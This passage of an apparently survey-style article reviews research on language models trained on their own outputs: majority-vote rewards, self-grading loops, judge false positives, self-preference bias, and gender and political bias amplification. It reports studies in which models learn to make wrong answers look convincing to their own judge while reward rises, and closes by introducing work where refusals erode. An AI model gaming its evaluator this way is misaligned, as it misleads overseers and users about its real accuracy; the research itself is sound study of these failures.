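| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 47.1 | 46.6 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7 | 43.4 | 44.9 |

In most rows, plain voting accounts for more of the gain than the safeguard does. SCRL's largest improvement comes mainly from one test, Minerva, where plain voting peaked at 14.5% and then got much worse, while SCRL reached 41.6%. The average gain on the other four tests is 2.8 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did slightly worse than plain voting on Minerva, so its caution can also hurt results when voting is working.

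Some of the other gains were measured on few questions. TTRL-Guard raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 15.6% to 24.1%, a relative increase of 54%. The test has 30 questions, so this is between two and three more right answers.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations. Two of the 24 are ties in which every method collapsed, both on AIME 2025 with models that started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy. At that level, right answers are too rare to win many votes, however carefully the votes are counted.

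None of these methods can detect a wrong answer that has a clear lead from the start. For example, SCRL accepts a wrong answer with 60% of the votes when the right answer has 30%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's samples usually can't reveal a mistaken majority without outside information.

The written reasoning offers some further evidence of whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the result about convergence, checked whether the steps of a solution already pointed to its own final answer or to a rival one. On MMLU, the steps favoured the solution's own answer 82% of the time in correct responses and 24% of the time in incorrect ones. They built a reward called CoVo from this, and report that it identified right answers more reliably during training than a majority vote did. The resulting models were barely more accurate, though. For all three models tested,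 CoVo beat majority voting on MATH-500 by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is one or two problems. Like the votes, these measurements come only from the model being trained.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to answers that pass a check with a tool. The paper finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, so the check matters most there. The check can overturn a wrong majority answer if the right answer is among the samples.

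## Letting the model judge its own answers

A vote works only if a program can tell which answers match. For essays or advice, a developer can have the model grade its own answers and train it on the grades. Yuan, Pang and colleagues did this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which they had first fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one out of five. They then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer over its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model wrote and graded the answers in the next round. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. It had also become a slightly better grader, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. But its answers had more than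 doubled in length, which may have raised its win rate, and its score on school mathematics had fallen from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to earn high grades without giving better answers.

### An audit with a hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, where the right answers are known. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the right answer. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. Zhou measured the model's true accuracy on 1,319 other problems, using an answer key that played no part in judging or training.

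Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.6% of its own answers. Afterwards it accepted 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Without the answer key, the higher acceptance rate would have looked like a large improvement.

The pass rate depends on the model's accuracy a, the share t of right answers that the judge accepts, and its false-positive rate f:

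pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651. The formula gives 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, which matches the measured pass rate. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. Even a judge that accepts every answer is mistaken only about the wrong ones, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a.

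| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8 billion, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4 billion, school mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
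| 4 billion, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The gap there is negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. On school mathematics with reasoning, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but few errors got through because the model made few to begin with.

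A higher pass rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient or that the answers had become more persuasive. To find out which, Zhou had the original model judge answers from before and after training. On a set of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had changed. The later wrong answers that it accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key instead, the gap stayed almost the same and accuracy rose by about three points.

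### What the suppressed reasoning limits

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main runs, turning off the model's reasoning mode and demanding a brief answer in a fixed format, to see what happens when a model makes many mistakes. The same 4-billion-parameter model gets 93% of these problems right when it solves them as a judge. The 73.5-point gap therefore shows how far a judge's verdicts can be from the truth, but not how far they usually are.

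A similar gap appeared in programming without any suppression. With its reasoning on, Qwen3-1.7B wrote correct programs for about 30% of recent LiveCodeBench problems, but when it judged its own programs, the pass rate was 27.5 points higher. Zhou then had it write 16 programs per problem and choose the best. The gap grew to 58.8 points, while the chosen programs passed the unit tests only 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt. This experiment involved no training, so it shows that selection by a weak judge can inflate the self-judged pass rate, but not that training would do the same.

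Chance also affects the result. In a rerun of the mathematics experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B, five runs differed only in their random seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of them, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

### Why other judges didn't catch the errors

An obvious remedy is to use a different judge, or several. Zhou had other models judge the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from one of the runs, and also tried a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B, which accepted an answer only if all three models accepted it.

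| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Panel of three | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B had supplied the training signal. If the three panel members' mistakes were independent, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%, of the later wrong answers. It actually accepted 55%, slightly fewer than Llama did alone. Averaged over all three runs, the panel accepted 65%.

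Zhou's explanation is that a judge that is shown an answer responds to how plausible it looks, and that different models find similar things plausible. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible then makes all the judges more likely to accept them. Under this assumption, Zhou proves that the problem persists with any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer. The real judges agreed only partly, so the proof describes an idealised version of the experiment.

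Training against the panel didn't change accuracy, but it raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem before giving a verdict didn't fix this either. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced after training. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the proposed answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the 128-problem test, even though the judge could still see the proposed answer.

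A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge that was told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times that, so the proposed answer must have influenced its working.

A related method hides the proposed answer from the judge. When Zhou used this as the reward in three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the false improvement, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

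Part of this success comes from the model being much more accurate as a judge than as a writer of answers. It solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% when it wrote the answers, so the judge's answer made a very good pseudo-label. The two roles are more evenly matched in ordinary self-training. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse because most of its solutions were wrong, and the gap widened from 58.8 to 63.7 points. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap narrowed from 37.8 to 22.7 points.

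Extra computation may have helped too. In the Gemma rerun, the model that solved the problems blind could write up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens. The method also needs answers that a program can match, so it doesn't yet work for essays.

A reply to Zhou states the main limitation in its title, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026). The reply also examines the judging prompts that come with eight popular software tools, including DeepEval, LangChain and MLflow. All the prompts ask for a single overall verdict while showing the judge the proposed answer. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem step by step, an approach that still let through 71.9% of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

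### Models that prefer their own answers

A model may also be a poor judge of its own work because it is biased toward its own way of writing. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its answers highly just because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each judge's choices with the combined verdict of three strong models from other families. When comparing its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters) chose its own 41.7 percentage points more often than the combined verdict did. The excess was only 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Models trained to reason also showed this bias, with an excess of 4.8 points for one with 32 billion parameters.

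Much of the preference seems to depend on style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same style, the excess for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having models judge selections instead of written text. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were scoring, but came back when the researchers added labels. Judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

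With ordinary text, a model can favour its own answers even when nobody tells it who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and even the judges with the weakest answers favoured their own.

A model that grades its own answers in a self-training loop may give higher grades to the answers most typical of it. Training would then reinforce its habits, including its usual mistakes. This is a greater danger than a general bias toward its own work, which would raise every grade without favouring any particular answer, since all the answers come from the same model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. It also finds that stronger models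 become less effective at checking themselves and more effective at checking models from other families.

This result can be consistent with the finding that larger models show less self-preference. A model can compare its work fairly with another's and still miss its own errors, because the mistakes that a strong model still makes are likely to be ones it also judges to be correct. The result is harder to reconcile with the *Mind the Gap* measurements, in which larger models gained relatively more from checking their own answers. Those measurements used base models, whereas *When Does Verification Pay Off?* included models with further training in reasoning and found that this training could strengthen the bias.

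### Self-checking that helped

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, improved three Qwen3 models using only their own answers and their own checks. They took questions in mathematics, science and programming from a public dataset and ignored the answers that came with them. Each model wrote eight solutions per question, then put each solution through three checks:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone and judged whether the guess matched the real question.
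2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the solution was correct.

The model repeated each check five times, and Lee and Liang kept a solution only if it passed every time. They then fine-tuned the model once on the remaining solutions. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
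|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 9.7 → 12.7 | 59.3 → 69.3 | 62.0 → 64.7 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 6.7 → 10.0 | 39.3 → 46.0 | 42.3 → 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 16.7 → 26.4 | 50.8 → 60.4 | 61.1 → 63.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 12.3 → 11.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 9.0 → 11.3 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 37.5 → 41.9 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

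The 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. (The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large because it adds the gains on the two tests in each subject.) Some of the other results are weak evidence about knowledge. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The smallest model began below that and ended close to it, so it probably learned to give a valid answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model started with a higher score than the one 13 times its size.

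The checks mattered in programming, where training the 4-billion-parameter model on its unfiltered solutions made it worse. In mathematics, asking the model only whether each solution was correct, again five times, gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full set of checks.

Repeating a check helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from one check to the next. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are wrong, and a single check accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. About 30% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If every wrong solution has a separate 60% chance of passing each time, requiring a solution to pass five checks reduces this share to 6%. But if the judge always accepts the same 60% of wrong solutions, the extra checks remove only right ones, and the share rises to 34%. Asking different questions about a solution may help because a mistake that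 always passes one check may fail another.

Lee and Liang also used the same checks to choose among eight solutions to each test problem, without training the model. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AIME score to 68.0%, close to the 69.3% the trained model reached with a single attempt. Training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to give answers it could already write and recognise, which is the kind of gain the generation-verification gap measures.

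### When the judge changes with the model

Lee and Liang trained each model only once. When training is repeated, each update changes the judge as well as the answers, because the same model writes and judges them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran Yuan and colleagues' method for three rounds on questions that test whether a model responds safely, and used GPT-5 to decide which answers were good. Llama-3.1-8B's share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 86.6% to 90.1%. Qwen3-4B's share also rose, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

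Llama-3.2-3B had started with better answers than Qwen2.5-7B, so poor initial answers can't explain its collapse. But it was a worse judge than Llama-3.1-8B. At the start, its verdicts matched GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues call this rate of agreement self-reward fidelity. The measure is imperfect because a judge that approved everything would match GPT-5 about 89% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B's answers but teach the model nothing.

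To test whether bad verdicts cause the decline, the researchers reversed some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts in the first round only. They then continued two versions of the training, one in which the updated model judged its own answers as usual and one in which a frozen copy of the original model judged them.

| Verdicts matching GPT-5's in round 1 | Change over rounds 2 and 3, updated judge (points) | Change over rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge (points) |
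|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

This is a fairly clear case of errors compounding. With 72.1% of verdicts matching, the model lost only about half a point in the first round, but it lost 12.8 points over the next two even though nobody tampered with the verdicts again. The errors in the first round had made the model a worse judge, so it passed on more errors in later rounds. The exact threshold is less certain, because it differed between models and these appear to be single runs.

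Freezing the judge lowered the score only slightly when training was going well. Without any reversed verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with an updated one. Zhu and colleagues also tried weakening the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. With this restriction, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, which was still below where it had started. Training on questions chosen to expose the judge's weaknesses brought Llama-3.1-8B down to 74.5%.

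Freezing the judge keeps it from getting worse, but the model being trained can still learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. When Zhou trained a Qwen model on the verdicts of a separate, frozen Llama model, the pass rate ended about 40 points above the Qwen model's true accuracy.

### Being right or looking right

At the start, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so filtering the model's answers would have raised the share that were right from 20.9% to 28.1%. A model that reproduced the accepted answers would have improved. Zhou's model didn't, probably because making answers look right increased its reward more than getting them right did. Even training on the true answers added only about three points, which suggests that the short format left little room for better mathematics. Wrong answers could still be made to look much better, and the judge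 rewarded those too.

Lee and Liang's models had several advantages. They could reason for up to 32,768 tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model already solved more than half of the AIME problems, so training had correct answers to reinforce. The judge also did more work, and there were no later rounds in which the model could learn what the judge would accept. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered most.

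Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds of self-rewarding training. But their reward is the response's log-probability, as in the theory of sharpening, so a model that became very sure of a wrong answer would count as a success. A judge that reads and criticises an answer could do better or worse than this reward, so the proof doesn't settle how well a model can judge its own answers.

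A loop can also start well and fail later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on its own answers to questions about its solutions, such as whether they were correct. Its accuracy on reasoning problems rose at first. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

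## Gender and political bias over repeated rounds

Self-Instruct warns that its method could amplify stereotypes but doesn't test this. Later researchers have tracked gender and political bias over several rounds in small models, using measures that sometimes give conflicting results.

### How researchers measure bias

One common test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and counts how often the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

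A likelihood gap compares the probability a model assigns to texts about different groups, such as biographies of women and of men. An error gap compares how often the model misclassifies members of each group. If it classifies 90% of female nurses as nurses but only 50% of male ones, the error gap for nurses is 40 percentage points.

Suppose a model choosing between "nurse" and "physician" gives "nurse" a probability of 95% for a woman's biography and 55% for a similar biography of a man. It chooses "nurse" both times, so it has no error gap, even though it treats the two differently. If further training lowers both probabilities by 10 points, the model chooses "physician" for the man and an error gap appears, but the difference in probability is still 40 points.

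Averages can also hide a bias. If the gap is 20 points in favour of men in one profession and 20 points in favour of women in another, the average is zero. Squaring the gaps before averaging them avoids this, but the result no longer shows whom the errors favour.

### Three generations of instructions from Gemma

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) studies the step in which a model writes new instructions from old ones. The researchers gave 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", to Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Gemma wrote five new instructions from each, then five from each of those, and repeated this once more to produce a third generation of 6,250. The researchers never trained Gemma on the instructions it wrote.

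They used three starting sets with low, middle and high levels of bias. For the embedding measure, they converted each instruction into a vector and counted it as biased if it was much closer to the average male-associated starting instruction than to the average female-associated one, or the reverse. For the rule-based measure, they counted how many of the instructions that mentioned gender paired it with a stereotypical occupation.

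| Starting set | Measure | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Embedding | 8.0% | 11.2% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| Middle | Embedding | 18.0% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| High | Embedding | 27.3% | 24.1% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
| Low | Rule-based | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Middle | Rule-based | 46.7% | 56.0% | 55.7% | 57.9% |
| High | Rule-based | 54.2% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.5% |

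Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that Gemma has its own level of bias, 11% to 13% on the embedding measure, and that the instructions move towards it from above or below. The low and middle sets ended near that level, but the high set was still at 20.3%. If it kept approaching 12% at the same rate, it would need about seven more generations to come within two points. The measure could also fall without a change in bias, because the researchers built the male and female averages from the starting instructions, and later instructions may move away from both as their topics change.

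The rule-based measure is less reassuring because it rises in two sets and barely changes in the third. But its starting values are consistent with counts of 1 in 5, 7 in 15 and 13 in 24, so the rise in the low set may start from a single stereotyped instruction.

The researchers also tried two remedies: adding a gender-swapped version of each gendered instruction, such as "male nurse" alongside "female nurse", and removing instructions that scored above 0.4 on the rule-based measure. As a control, they added neutral instructions to match the size of the gender-swapped set. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the gender associated with an instruction and measured the difference between the probabilities it gave to "male" and "female".

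| Treatment | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Filter | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 |
| Extra neutral instructions | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 |

Gender-swapped copies reduced the average score by 91%, but this result is close to guaranteed, because a classifier is unlikely to predict one gender more often when the data contain a male and a female version of everything. A language model trained on the data could still write differently about male and female nurses, just as balancing the labels in Self-Instruct didn't change what GPT-3 associated with each label. The filter had mixed results and nearly doubled the score for the middle set.

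Without any treatment, the starting set with the least bias got the worst score from the classifier. The other two measures give the opposite order, so a claim that bias rose or fell in this experiment depends heavily on the measure.

### Qwen retrained on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write the same number of new biographies and retrained it on them, repeating this for five rounds.

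In one version, Qwen continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so about half of the text was human-written. In the other, Qwen read three human examples and wrote a whole biography. The researchers ran both versions with carried-over rounds and with reset rounds.

To test for bias, they gave Qwen about 19,600 other human-written biographies and had it choose between the right profession and a similar one. For each profession, they subtracted the share of women whose profession it chose correctly from the same share for men. They then squared these gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root. The table gives the result in percentage points.

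| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies again | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continuations, carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations, reset | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies, reset | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

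The top row makes this the best evidence of amplification among the three experiments. More training on human text slightly narrowed the error gap, while one round on self-generated text widened it in all four runs. The evidence that errors compound is weaker, because no run got worse in every round. Proskurina and colleagues report a stronger effect with carried-over rounds, but only for the continuations. They report no repeat runs, so some of the change between rounds may be chance.

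Several changes followed familiar stereotypes. With continuations and carried-over rounds, the gap for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women. For attorneys it grew from 21 to 49 points in favour of men, and for professors from 22 to 31. But the gap for surgeons disappeared, and the gap for fashion models went from 21 points in women's favour in round 4 to 24 points in men's favour in round 5. That reversal hardly affects the overall score, which ignores direction. Attorneys, nurses and pastors account for 57% of the sum of squared gaps in the last round.

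The other measures give weaker support. In the same run, Qwen's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. These percentages appear to come from 320 sentence pairs, which would make the difference about seven pairs. The likelihood gap, with men's biographies less predictable than women's, grew from 0.093 to 0.106, but it also reached 0.103 with human text. More than three quarters of the initial gap comes from one profession, modeling. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, the bias score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020, but the paper reports no SoFA scores for the human-text control.

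Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model loses general ability. The first-round results fit this, since the error gap widened by about 3 to 4 points while accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 42.1% to 40.6% at worst. They also cite improving perplexity as a sign that the model kept its general ability, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only reflect more predictable text.

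Training on human biographies as a control helps to separate bias from loss of quality. After four rounds on continuations with carried-over weights, Qwen's MMLU accuracy was 33.8%, compared with 34.6% after four rounds on the human biographies. Most of the loss of general ability therefore came from repeated training on biographies, whoever wrote them, but the wider error gap appeared only with self-generated text.

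A severe loss of quality can make a model look fairer. With whole biographies and carried-over rounds, Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. The gender gap for attorneys shrank from 44 points in round 2 to almost nothing in round 5. A model that gives the same answer for every biography treats men and women alike, so the gap probably shrank because Qwen's answers depended less on the text.

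### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), who did not work on Self-Instruct, tracked political bias over ten rounds of training in *Bias Amplification*. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. GPT-2 then wrote 1,518 articles, which became the training data for the next round. It wrote each one in pieces, by continuing the headline and successive passages of a human-written article, and always chose the most probable token.

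A classifier labelled each article as left, centre or right. Before training on the news articles, GPT-2's output was 46.8% right and 47.9% centre, which leaves about 5% for the left. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. Self-training then raised it to 67.6% by round 6, and it levelled off after that. The centre share stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared.

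In one example, an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy used the term "undocumented immigrants". After training on human articles, GPT-2 wrote "illegal immigrants" in its version, and by round 4 it described the president as "a man of action".

The text also deteriorated over the rounds, which makes the labels less reliable. By round 10, much of the same article was just the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. The classifier scored about 0.92 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall for articles by human journalists, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well it labels repetitive machine text. Some of the apparent shift to the right could therefore come from how the classifier responds to GPT-2's writing.

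They tried three remedies. Training for five times as long reduced the bias in early rounds but not later ones, and made the text worse. Including 10% human articles in each round worked much better. The right-leaning share was 41.9% in round 10, and quality did not collapse. Keeping all the earlier data gave a share of 42.7%. Both figures are below the 53.7% at the start of self-training but above the 33.3% in the human data.

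Another run began with centrist articles only. Adding human articles again protected the quality of the text, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that bias can grow without model collapse. They are right that it can, but all the human articles in this run were centrist too, so adding them pushed GPT-2 towards the centre and could not correct the bias.

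The researchers also looked for separate causes inside the model. Across 66 trained versions of GPT-2, changes in political bias correlated with changes in the weights of 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons they examined, and changes in text quality with 1,033. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance, so the overlap doesn't suggest a shared cause. But these correlations can't establish that the neurons caused either change.

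### Cases where bias fell

Training on a model's text can also lower measured bias. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, included controls in which Llama-3.1-8B trained on stories or code from an unmodified model. They tested it on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. The questions they used leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

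tendency to choose the stereotyped answer × share of questions answered wrongly × 100

After three passes over the data, the score had fallen by 3.4 points with stories and 7.9 with code. After six passes, it had fallen by 6.4 points with stories and 6.9 with code. In another control with stories, however, the score rose by 0.9 points, so the benefit may depend on details of the set-up.

The score can also fall without any change in the model's stereotypes. If the tendency is 0.4 and the model answers 40% of the questions wrongly, the score is 16. If it learns to say "unknown" more often and answers only 20% wrongly, the score falls to 8, even if it favours the same groups as before whenever it names one. Users would still benefit. Cho and colleagues trained on one batch of data, so their controls can't show what happens over repeated rounds.

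Repeated rounds don't always strengthen a harmful tendency either. Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 loop produced fewer toxic completions over time when it used beam search.

Model size could explain some of these differences. Llama-3.1-8B has about three times as many parameters as Gemma-2-2b, 16 times as many as the Qwen model and about 65 times as many as the small version of GPT-2. It was also trained to respond to users, unlike the Qwen and GPT-2 models. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results don't show how quickly, or even in which direction, a leading model's bias would change.

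### When a model's own leanings take over

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, explain growing bias through iterated learning. Cognitive scientists developed this theory to study how language and culture change when each generation learns from the one before. Each learner has the same prior, a set of probabilities for different hypotheses before it sees any examples. It updates these by Bayes' rule:

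P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P₀(h)

Here P₀(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, and P(d | h) is the probability of seeing examples d if h is true. The learner adopts the most probable hypothesis and uses it to produce examples for the next learner.

Suppose each learner must decide whether a news outlet leans right or left, and starts with a 60% prior for "right". Articles from a right-leaning outlet sound right-wing 55% of the time, and articles from a left-leaning one 45% of the time. After a single article that sounds left-wing, the probability of "right" is 0.6 × 0.45 / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55), or 55%. With a prior of only 60%, the learner and every later one therefore choose "right" every time, whichever article they read.

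The result changes if each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability. Over a long chain, "right" then comes up 60% of the time, the same as in the prior. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes this classic result as transmitted information coming to mirror the minds of the learners. Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors illustrates the same difference between sampling an answer and always giving the most probable one.

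Clearer evidence also reduces the influence of the prior. If the articles matched the outlet's leaning 80% of the time, one left-wing article would lower the probability that the outlet is right-wing to 27%, and the learner would follow the evidence.

Ren and colleagues prove that if each learner in a chain adopts the most probable hypothesis, a long enough chain ends at a peak of the prior. A filter can change the outcome by ruling out some hypotheses. More examples per round slow the process because they give the data more weight relative to the prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the theory to repeated fine-tuning, likewise describes its sample of 50,000 passages as large enough to slow the growth of a model's biases but not to stop it.

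Their experiments mostly agree with the theory, though none of them measured social bias. In one, a model repeatedly wrote acronyms after reading its own earlier ones, and the share that were common words rose from 10–50% to 44–98%. When the researchers passed only acronyms that were not common words to the next round, the share ended at 22–50%. In another, Llama-2-7B wrote longer answers as preference training continued, and telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this.

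The proof requires every learner to update exactly by Bayes' rule, which fine-tuning does only approximately, so growth is not inevitable in practice. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that most of the behavioural traits they studied stayed the same or faded.

Gemma's embedding scores fit the theory best among the results of the three bias experiments, because they moved towards a similar level from above and below. Gemma sampled its instructions at a temperature of 0.7, so a level between zero and 100% is also plausible. The rule-based scores don't show the same convergence.

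The Qwen results fit this explanation less well. If the pretrained model represents the prior, the biases that grow should be ones it already had, but its error gap for attorneys was almost zero before it trained on any biographies. The gap was 21 points after training on human biographies and 49 after five rounds of self-training. The model trained on human biographies could be the prior instead, but it also had a large gap for pastors, which didn't grow.

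For GPT-2, the theory correctly predicts that left-leaning articles would disappear, since GPT-2 rarely wrote them to begin with. It doesn't explain why right-leaning articles became more common and centrist ones didn't, even though GPT-2 had started with slightly more centrist articles than right-leaning ones. The theory helps explain why including 10% human articles made such a difference. It assumes that each learner learns only from the previous one's output, whereas a regular supply of balanced human articles gives every new model evidence against its own leaning.

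## Personality traits and refusals over repeated rounds

The theory of iterated learning predicts that a model trained repeatedly on its own output will drift towards its own leanings. Two studies from 2026 followed behaviour over repeated rounds, and they seem to disagree. Roe and colleagues gave models a personality trait and found that it usually held steady or faded. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), models that initially refused harmful requests ended up complying with almost all of them.

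### Seven traits fed back into the model

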